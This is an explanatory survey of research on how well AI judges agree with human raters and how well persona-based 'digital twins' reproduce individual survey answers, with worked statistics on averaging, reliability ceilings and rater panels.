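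Some of this bias is a preference for the judge's own work. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Part of that preference may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that when strong models prefer their own answers, those answers are often objectively better, although the models also favour their own answers when they are wrong. A judge can also favour systems for their style, such as those that use the most headings and bullet points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that judges' bias about length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one developer's judge may not work for another's.

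### Comparing a judge with an average

The way researchers set up the comparison can make a judge look better than it is. Many studies compare the judge with the average of several raters but compare individual raters with one another. An average contains less noise than a single rating, so it is easier to match.

The standard model of noisy ratings shows how much easier. If a single rater has reliability ρ and the average of the panel has reliability R, a new rater who is just like the others will correlate with the panel's average at

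√(ρ · R)

When any two of three raters correlate at ρ = 0.50, the reliability of their average, R, is 0.75, and a judge exactly as good as a person will correlate with that average at 0.61. The judge will seem better than a person if this figure is compared with the 0.50 between raters. A judge that correlates at only 0.41 with individual raters will reach 0.50 against the average and seem to be their equal.

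In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) checked two judges on 198 chatbot answers, each rated by three people. The judges' correlations with the average human score were 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Both were higher than the agreement between the human raters, and the researchers say averaging is the likely reason.

The advantage of comparing AI judges with combined labels doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges had kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts. Their kappas with individual experts were 0.66 to 0.88, still close to the range of 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

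A fairer method is to leave out each person in turn and compare that person with the rest of the panel. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) used this method to reanalyse three published tests in which judges had rated summaries of computer code, the notes programmers attach to their changes, and the readability of code. By this standard, the best judge from each original study scored below people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than those older judges.

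### Choosing items and averaging over them

Correlation also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a judge and a person both rate answers with a noise variance of 1. If the true quality of the answers also has a variance of 1, their ratings correlate at 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. If a researcher picks more very good and very bad answers, so that the variance of true quality rises to 4, the correlation becomes 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. The judge's errors are the same size in both cases. Its correlation with the person will be lower than 0.80 if it is used to compare answers of similar quality.

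People rated 300 of the 2,500 text samples in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The researcher chose those 300 to include low, middling and high scores from the AI judges. As the paper warns, this widened the range of scores, which probably raised the correlations between the human and AI ratings.

The correlations for single samples ranged from only 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Noise in the human ratings limited how high these correlations could be. Deference ratings had a reliability of 0.20, which put the ceiling at about 0.45, far above the observed correlation. Guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.43 and a ceiling of about 0.66, so the observed correlation was close to the maximum. Averaging the scores for each model raised the range of correlations to between 0.38 and 0.78.

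But averaging removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. In the same study, the judges' average verbosity scores for the models correlated at 0.87 with the models' word counts, compared with 0.44 for people's scores. The judges were treating verbosity as little more than length, and averaging more samples would not correct this error.

### Mixing easy items with contested ones

An overall score can also hide large differences between easy items and disputed ones. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting the items by how far people agree on them and scoring the judge separately on each group. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet judged 10,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects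 for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge did worse than a person on the items with the clearest answers and better on items where people disagreed, so overall it seems to be as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues argue that its apparent success on disputed items means little, because even random labels can look good there. When two people give an item different labels, they don't agree with each other at all, so a label chosen at random can't agree with them any less.

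He and colleagues point out that because the groups depend on how far the raters agreed, the raters are bound to look bad on disputed items, whereas the judge's ratings weren't used to form the groups. To test the effect of this, they put a person in the judge's role. They left out one rater, used the others to decide which items were disputed, and compared that person with the rest. On disputed code summaries, the person left out seemed to beat the other raters at judging whether a summary covered the content, as GPT-4-turbo had. The judge's apparent advantage there is therefore not evidence that it was better than a person.

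The same reasoning makes the judge's shortfall on clear items look smaller. The alpha of 1.00 is guaranteed because all five people agreed on these items, but a sixth person wouldn't have matched them every time. Elangovan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of a fairer benchmark. If one of the five raters is left out at random, the other four will agree with one another on about 63% of the items. These are the 58% on which all five agreed, plus a fifth of the 25% on which exactly one person dissented. The omitted rater matches the other four on 58 out of every 63 such items, or 92%. The judge matched the majority on 89% of the unanimous items and 78% of those with one dissenter, so it would match the four on about 88%, which is about four points below the omitted rater.

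Later studies confirm that judges do worse where people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators for each turn of a conversation and found that the judge performed better when the annotators agreed more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern when it left out one of three human coders at a time, and it attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and instructions rather than model errors. That explanation is a reasonable defence of a judge whose mistakes fall mainly on disputed items.

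An AI judge can agree with a human about as well as two humans agree with each other and still get many clear cases wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied what chatbots do when a user disputes something they have said. A judge chose one of four labels for what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. But where both coders had chosen the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reduced the four labels to two, whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85.2%. The judge was good enough for the two-label question, but comparing the kappas would not have revealed its poor performance on the four-label one.

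On some tasks, people hardly disagree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between raters was 0.967. If an AI judge's ratings differ much from those of such a panel, disagreement among the raters can't explain the difference.

### Judges that agree with one another

When human ratings are scarce, researchers often check an AI judge against other AI judges. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agreement means much. They had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges then rated how thoroughly each analysis carried out the four steps of the court's legal test.

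The AI judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But the judges' correlations with the students' average scores were only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' consistency reflected a pattern that models share rather than human judgment.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and their scores were within one point of one another 87% of the time. With so little variation between the analyses, small disagreements were enough to push alpha close to zero. If one student's reliability is roughly 0.09, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and a perfect predictor would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. A fourth student would correlate with it at about 0.14, lower than any of the judges. Even if judges and students were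 responding to exactly the same qualities, with independent noise, the expected correlation would be only about 0.31. The judges averaged 0.24, and with 22 cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The ratings of the separate steps show better signs of a shared pattern. The students rated the analyses lowest on the last step, deciding whether restricting someone's speech had been necessary in a democratic society, and the judges rated that step more generously. If three judges all overrate the hardest part of a legal analysis, they will agree with one another, and adding a fourth with the same tendency won't expose the error.

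A judge's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, both already in commercial use, gave verdicts that were more than 95% consistent when the test was repeated but depended heavily on which answer was presented first.

Han and Kim's results suggest that disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. On its own, GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs of systems, and half of those verdicts were wrong. Keeping only the verdicts that Claude Haiku 4.5 shared left eight, seven of them right, and 15 pairs without a verdict. But the two judges closest to the voters, Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the same single mistake, so checking them against each other didn't help. Han and Kim also cite Arena's finding that when twelve judges unanimously preferred one response,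 the user had voted for it only 60.6% of the time. Some of those users may have voted carelessly, so this figure doesn't give the judges' error rate.

### What a good score does support

The limits Dorner and colleagues derive describe the worst case. An 85% agreement rate is compatible with a 15-point bias only if all of the judge's errors go in the same direction. If 60% of the errors are false passes and 40% are false fails, the bias is 3 points. For two systems to swap places, the judge's bias must also differ between them. A judge that is equally lenient towards both doesn't change their ranking.

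Some judges do well in careful checks. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond after someone breaks into a computer system. A security expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores were within a point of the judges' for 98% of the tasks, and no judge noticeably favoured systems from its own developer.

The worst case also assumes that the agreement rate is all anyone knows. Researchers who have human ratings can count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a developer settles on a judge and a prompt, then draws 400 new answers at random from those that one chatbot gives to its real users. A panel passes or fails each answer, and the judge's verdict matches the panel's on 340. The agreement rate is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. The developer can then make the following claim:

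*On answers like these, from this chatbot, this judge with this prompt gives the same verdict as a panel of this kind between 81.5% and 88.5% of the time.*

If the 60 disagreements consist of 36 false passes and 24 false fails, the developer can also estimate that the judge's pass rate for this chatbot is about 3 points too high, give or take 3.8 points. The bias is very unlikely to be more than 7 points, though based on the agreement rate alone it could have been as high as 15. To compare two chatbots, the developer needs a sample like this from each. With 400 answers from each, the margin of error for the difference between the two biases is about 5.4 points, which is small enough to confirm a ten-point lead but not a two-point one. A smaller margin requires more human ratings, and Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the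 number of ratings needed.

A high agreement score shows only that the judge matched human ratings under the conditions tested. A new version of the chatbot may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting, and a new group of users may ask different questions. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings from one benchmark to another.

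## Whether a persona reproduces a person or a group average

A digital twin can score well either because its answers reflect something about the person it imitates or because they are close to what almost anyone would say. To find out which, researchers have to check how well the model does with less information about the person, or none.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues did this on a large scale in a September 2026 *Science Advances* paper. They invited people who had answered Toubia and colleagues' 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. The 1,784 participants each took part in seven or eight studies on average between April and June 2025. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

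To make each twin, they put the person's earlier answers into a prompt of about 128,000 characters and asked GPT-4.1 to answer the new questions as that person. The prompt included 279 answers about personality, 85 from tests of cognitive ability and 14 about demographics, along with the person's choices in pricing tasks and classic experiments. Many of the new studies used unpublished material, so their results were less likely to be in the model's training data.

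The researchers compared the twins with random answers, an "empty persona" given no information about the person, and personas given only the 14 demographic answers.

| Method | Individual accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The empty persona's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

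Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. It raised the correlation more clearly, but only to about 0.20. If a company used twins to pick the half of its customers who are keenest on a product, and the ratings followed a bell curve, about 56% of the customers it picked would really be in the keener half. Using demographics alone, about 55% would be, compared with 50% if it picked at random.

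### What an accuracy of 0.748 is worth

Measured against the consistency of 0.817 that Toubia and colleagues found when people answered twice, the twins reach 92%, slightly more than the 88% in the original study. But random answers reach 77% (0.629 / 0.817), so it is again more informative to count from chance:

share of the distance covered = (0.748 − 0.629) / (0.817 − 0.629) = 0.63

The twins cover about 63% of the distance from random answers to people's own consistency. Demographic personas cover 62% and the empty persona covers 56%, so the model covers more than half the distance without any information about the person.

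The 63% is approximate because the consistency figure of 0.817 comes from other tasks. If people's consistency on the new questions were 0.78, the twins would have covered 79% of the distance, and if it were 0.85, 54%. The tiny gap in accuracy between full twins and demographic personas doesn't depend on people's consistency.

### Why accuracy rewards bland answers

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This doesn't lower individual accuracy and can raise it. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random answer will miss by a third of the scale on average, for an accuracy of 0.67. Answering 0.5 every time will miss by a quarter on average, for an accuracy of 0.75.

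The conflict is easiest to see with squared errors. If the twins' average answer is right, their average squared error is

error = S² + T² − 2rST

Here S is the standard deviation of people's answers, T is that of the twins' answers, and r is the correlation between them. The error is smallest when T = rS. With a correlation of 0.2, the error is smallest when the twins' answers vary only a fifth as much as people's. Twins that varied as much as people would have an error of 1.6 S², which is worse than the error of S² from giving everyone the average answer. A developer who tunes twins for accuracy will therefore tend to make them too similar to one another, unless the correlation is high.

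For the same reason, accuracy can hide real improvements. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation was 0.105 for demographic personas and 0.555 for full twins. The full twins were much better at identifying who felt less in control, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Five distortions

One of the five ways in which Peng and colleagues found that the twins differed from people was a lack of variation. They call this "insufficient individuation", meaning that the personal information changes the model's answers too little. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from the person's answer but only 18% away from that of an empty persona, which is the model without the personal information.

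The second distortion is stereotyping. The stronger evidence for it is that adding personal answers to demographics improved accuracy so little. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of the demographic personas, differing by 13% of the scale, but this is weak evidence because two sets of bland answers will be close however the model produced them.

Third, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Moderates may be easier to match because their answers are nearer the middle of the scale, but this wouldn't obviously explain the differences by education and income.

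The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to test public reaction to a new AI product would therefore risk getting too favourable an answer.

The fifth distortion is "hyper-rationality". The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show two well-known effects in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. People also tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, which suggests that memorization can make twins look more human than they are. Peng and colleagues think the model drew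 on what it had learned about the published experiment.

These biases remain when researchers average over many twins. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The average of five randomly chosen people would differ from the human average by about as much. Peng and colleagues used a rougher approximation and estimated ten people.

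### The typical answer for a profile

Twins often miss both the person and the group average. *Answering the persona, not the person* proposes that the model predicts what someone with the given profile would typically say and gives that answer nearly every time. Real people with the same profile disagree. For example, two 47-year-old Polish women with the same education and similar values may hold opposite views on immigration, but personas with their profiles will probably give much the same answer.

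To test this, the researchers took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person with 31 facts: the country, nine facts such as age, health and income, and 21 answers about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. For comparison, the researchers estimated the average human answer for each person's profile, using a regression fitted to other people's answers.

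| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the profile average | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the actual person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance the profile explains (human total = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained (human total = 1) | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The profile explains about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. The same profile produces two to three times as much variation among the personas and leaves little unexplained. The researchers call this over-determination.

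The last row shows how many independent patterns there are in the 15 answers. The measure is

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the questions. It equals 15 if no two questions are related and 1 if all the answers rise and fall together. Because personas rely on the same few facts for many questions, their answers move together more than people's do.

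The correlations in the table are almost exactly what the explanation predicts. If a persona's answer carries information about the person only through the profile, its correlation with the person should equal its correlation with the profile average times the profile average's correlation with the person. For Gemini this is 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, compared with 0.28 observed, and for GPT-5-mini it is 0.24, compared with 0.26. The models had no other information about these people, so their answers could hardly have reflected anything beyond the profile. But the regression used only the same profile and reached 0.44, so the models also failed to use much of the information in it.

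One reason is that models often get the typical answer wrong. About 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people. Across the 15 questions, the personas' average differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. These errors weaken the paper's claim that personas are closer to the typical answer than real people are. Before adjustment, Gemini's squared distance from the profile average was slightly larger than people's (0.83 against 0.81), and GPT-5-mini's was only slightly smaller (0.77). After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, the distances fell to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini.

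Asking a persona the same question again doesn't restore the missing variation. The researchers put each question to 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini personas three times, and two answers from the same persona were identical 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeats was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. Differences between people are also more stable. A person who distrusts politicians will probably still distrust them next month, but a persona that gives an unusual answer may give the usual one when asked again.

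In another experiment, the persona's answer about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's, for whom country mattered more. The model seems to rely most on the fact closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question, the variation that came from the profile fell by about half. The share of personas choosing the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, but a user couldn't tell from the answers that important information was missing.

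Both models are small and relatively old. All the prompts were in English, even for people who had answered in other languages. One of the paper's two authors, Laurent Florès, founded a company that sells synthetic samples.

### Whether more information helps

Telling a model a person's demographics alone does little to help it reproduce that person's answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 31 questions that Americans had answered in the World Values Survey. The models answered either with no persona or as a person with up to eight known characteristics, such as age, income and religion. Adding the persona changed the share of answers that exactly matched the real respondent's from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Random answers matched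 27.3% of the time.

The changes were larger for some small groups than on average. With Llama-2-13B, personas raised the match for 45 people with little education from 32.9% to 36.2%, but lowered it from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job. These groups are small, so chance may have played a part. Still, a persona can worsen the answers for a particular group while the overall score stays the same.

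Better models get a little more from the same kind of information. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas for 500 members of a Dutch household panel who answer surveys year after year. They built the personas from information collected before 2023 and tested them on the same people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers. This rose to 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, 52.1% after adding a summary of the person's past answers, and 53.1% when the prompt also included the past answers most relevant to the question.

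The relevance of the information a model gets about a person probably matters more than the amount. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites Florès's separate analysis of Toubia and colleagues' twins, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Park and colleagues' interviews clearly improved on demographics, but both the interviews and many of the survey questions were about people's lives and views. Knowing how somebody talks about religion should help a model predict whether they pray, but it may be little help in predicting how they would rate an algorithm for screening job applicants.

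When a model invents a persona's details instead of using ones a person has supplied, a longer biography can make the persona more convincing but less accurate. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that includes several of the researchers behind the 19 studies, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer persona descriptions push simulated results in a progressive direction. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite work on election forecasts in which simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as a model generated more of their attributes.

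### Getting the spread of answers right

More information may still help personas match the spread of answers in a group, even if it does little to help them match individuals. Jia and colleagues compared the personas' spread of answers with people's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. For GPT-5.4, the divergence fell from 0.53 without personas to 0.31 with relevant past answers.

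A study by Prolific seems to contradict this. Prolific sells access to human participants for online surveys, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, and an AI system also interviewed them. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating each person from their demographics roughly tripled the error in the spread of answers, compared with asking the model how the population would divide. Adding the interviews halved the loss of variation, but the simulation still did worse than the single question about the population.

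The two studies' results probably differ because they used different baselines. Jia and colleagues asked the model the same question 500 times without a persona, and a model tends to repeat its most likely answer when the prompt stays the same. Almost any variety in the prompts would improve on that. The baseline in the Prolific study asked the model to estimate the whole distribution directly, which is much harder to beat.

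Suppose 45% of people prefer option A, 35% prefer B and 20% prefer C. A model may have learned these figures, but if every persona picks the most likely option, all of them will pick A. The simulation then correctly identifies the most popular option but overstates its support by 55 percentage points. This is consistent with a remark by the study's first author that the method that was worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one.

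The researchers cut the error by 35% to 48% by asking each persona for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice. In the example, each persona could then answer 45%, 35% and 20%, and the average would be right. As with semantic similarity rating, this restores only the group's spread, and the individual personas may all be giving the same probabilities. No method in the study was as accurate as a second human sample.

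*The Persona Fidelity Gap* shows that personas can be much more alike in their tastes than real customers are. It used reviews by about 268,000 Amazon customers to map them by taste, with similar customers close together, and then placed personas on the same map. Personas based on a real customer's history were far more realistic than freely invented ones, and they ranked products correctly 72% to 85% of the time. But they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real customers' range of tastes. On a scale where 1 means identical tastes, the average similarity within a group of personas was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched customers. A shop that tested its catalogue on these personas could learn which products are popular but miss products that a minority loves.

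Personas also have trouble reproducing the groups that people's opinions form. Jia and colleagues clustered people by their answers, did the same with the personas, and compared the results using an index that is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance. The index was 0.011 or lower in 11 of 12 combinations of model and persona type. Errors were fairly even across gender, age and household type, so the problem wasn't confined to one of these demographic groups.

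### Whether newer models change the picture

Peng and colleagues repeated their test with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose best result was a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Today's strongest models are newer than any of these and may perform differently.

Another of their experiments gives a better reason to expect slow progress. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on some participants' answers to each new question and had it predict the other participants' answers from the same personal information the twins used. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A better method might find more, but the 500 earlier answers may lack much of what determined people's answers to the new questions. If so, a more capable language model can't recover it from them either.

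Studies with more recent models support the same conclusion. The three models Jia and colleagues tested each matched between 51% and 54% of answers when given relevant past answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center report that found similar match rates whether models used a little reasoning or a lot.

Training models to be assistants may be part of the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* also cites a comparison on Pew survey data in which base models, which have not had this training, gave more human-like spreads of answers than the finished assistants. Training a model to give the best answer could well make it worse at reproducing the range of answers people give.

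The most encouraging recent result is from Park and colleagues' revised study, where twins built with Claude Opus 5.5 did well on attitude questions but not in games played for real money. Its results therefore probably differ from those of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues more because of how closely the new questions resemble the information the twins already have than because of the models.

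### Which uses survive

Typical answers are useful for learning about a group. An economics paper by Luttmer and co-authors found that a model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, as one would expect if the model leaves out individual quirks. *Answering the persona, not the person* recommends personas for exploring the likely direction of an effect, testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups. Jia and colleagues also recommend them for early tests of a survey, particularly to find out which questions will give stable results and which need checking with people. If a persona study gives a misleading result in this kind of work, the human study that follows can still correct it.

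Comparisons between groups still need some care. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study of the same European survey in which the correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52 for a typical question once the personas included the country's name. That is high enough to suggest where opinions might differ, but too low to rank countries.

Estimating percentages is riskier, especially on new subjects. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated results with real polls for Verasight, which sells surveys of people. The system came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but on newer or less prominent questions it was off by up to 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so the model may have learned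 the answer from published polls, whereas clients usually pay for surveys about things nobody has asked yet.

Personas are a poor choice for studying disagreement or minority opinion. The Pew Research Center, which does not use AI answers in its published findings, says studies have found that such answers stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much the public disagrees. Personas are also a poor choice for market segmentation, which depends on the differences between people that personas lose.

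Predicting individuals is the hardest use to defend, although twins can rank people on a new question without needing anyone's answers to it. In the 19 studies, they did so about as well as XGBoost did after training on 180 participants' answers to the question. That may be useful to a researcher who only wants a rough idea of whom to interview first. But surveying 180 people would also give the group's average to within about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with the twins' typical error of 0.35.

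Peng and colleagues also mention proposals for twins that negotiate, work or date on somebody's behalf. Errors about different people may cancel out in a survey, but they can't when a twin negotiates for one person. That person may not want what a typical answer would give them.

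## Whether the human ratings are a sound standard

Unlike a digital twin, which should match one particular person's answers, an AI judge has no definite target. Researchers compare it with whichever raters they hired, and other raters might have given different scores.

Researchers often validate AI judges on SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, but a judge's agreement with the ratings can depend heavily on which raters are used. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

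### Experts and crowdworkers

The crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, because they agreed with one another fairly well. The judge wasn't unusually bad at predicting them either, since the experts did no better:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
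| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Narayanan tested six versions of the model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the model grew, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Reliability can't reveal the problem, because researchers calculate it within one panel. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83, so both panels had correlation ceilings of about 0.9. A panel's "true value" is only the average for raters like its own members, so experts and crowdworkers can have quite different true values. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation between two panels by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

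0.040 / √(0.792 × 0.829) = 0.049

Even with endless members, the two panels would therefore hardly agree on coherence.

Narayanan adds a test that does separate them. Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between groups:

η² = Σ n(g) · (ȳ(g) − ȳ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is a summary's rating, ȳ is the average of all the ratings, ȳ(g) is the average for group g, and n(g) is the number of summaries in it. The first sum runs over the groups and the second over the summaries. Suppose system A's two summaries get a 4 and a 5, and system B's get a 2 and a 3. The overall average is 3.5 and η² is 4/5, or 0.8. If A's summaries get a 2 and a 5 and B's get a 3 and a 4, both systems average 3.5 and η² is 0. A panel could give either set of ratings with perfect reliability, but only the first set gives any evidence about which system is better.

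Narayanan grouped the summaries by system and calculated η², the share of the variation in ratings explained by which system wrote the summary. Depending on the quality being rated, η² was 0.18 to 0.34 for the experts and 0.32 to 0.45 for the judge. For the crowd it was 0.006 to 0.012, and chance alone would give about 0.009. People use the benchmark to find out which systems write better summaries, but the crowd's ratings contain no detectable information about that.

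However, a high η² doesn't show that ratings are valid. Summary length has an η² of 0.34, higher than the experts' average of 0.27, so a program that only counted words would pass the test. Narayanan therefore treats the test as a way to rule a panel out, and only when the purpose is to compare systems.

It is still unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Their ratings varied somewhat by article, but article and system together account for at most 17% of the variation in the panel's average, so most of what they agreed on must be specific to individual summaries. Narayanan found that it wasn't length or a general impression of quality shared with the experts, whose overall scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.07. A clerical error could also explain the figures. If somebody had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers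 would still agree with one another and the systems would look alike. Narayanan checked the data against published agreement figures, but moving a summary's five ratings together wouldn't change those figures.

Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The crowdworkers here had passed a screening, spoke English as their first language and earned an average of $12 an hour. They also rated only once, while the experts rated everything twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. In the first round, they agreed less than the crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.49.

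The results show that the panels aren't interchangeable, on one dataset, with one family of judges and one style of prompt. They don't prove that the experts are right. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) extends the finding to two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which also agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on every quality except fluency. Repeating the comparison on other datasets is harder. Narayanan examined 13 that researchers use to validate judges, and only SummEval had what the comparison needs, including separate ratings of the same items by two identifiable panels. Most of the others don't have two such panels, and some publish only combined labels. Two keep only the three most similar of up to five ratings, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

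In other fields, the gap between experts and crowdworkers seems to be smaller. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' ratings on 21 aspects of supportive conversation. Agreement between the groups, measured by a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 aspects, so a developer who adjusted a judge to match the crowdworkers would make it more generous than the experts on most aspects.

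The right panel depends on the purpose. If a company wants to know whether ordinary customers find a chatbot comforting, the customers' ratings are the right standard, and experts can only guess at them. If it wants to know whether a summary contradicts its source article, ordinary readers may miss the contradiction.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Even a well-chosen panel can give misleading ratings if the question allows more than one answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both answers. Comparing the labels doesn't show which of these is the case.

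Suppose somebody writes "Nice work, genius" under a stranger's post, and a rater has to say whether the comment is toxic. She thinks it could be friendly or sarcastic, so both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable, but she has to choose one and answers "no". One AI judge also accepts both answers but gives "yes" when it has to choose. A second judge accepts only the friendly reading and gives "no".

On a normal agreement test, only the second judge matches the rater, although the first judge assesses the comment the same way she does. A website that wants to remove anything people could reasonably find toxic would do better with the first judge, but the test would lead it to pick the second.

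Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this situation *rating indeterminacy* in "Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy". In their terms, a rater's *response set* is the set of answers the rater finds reasonable, and *forced choice* is the instruction to pick one.

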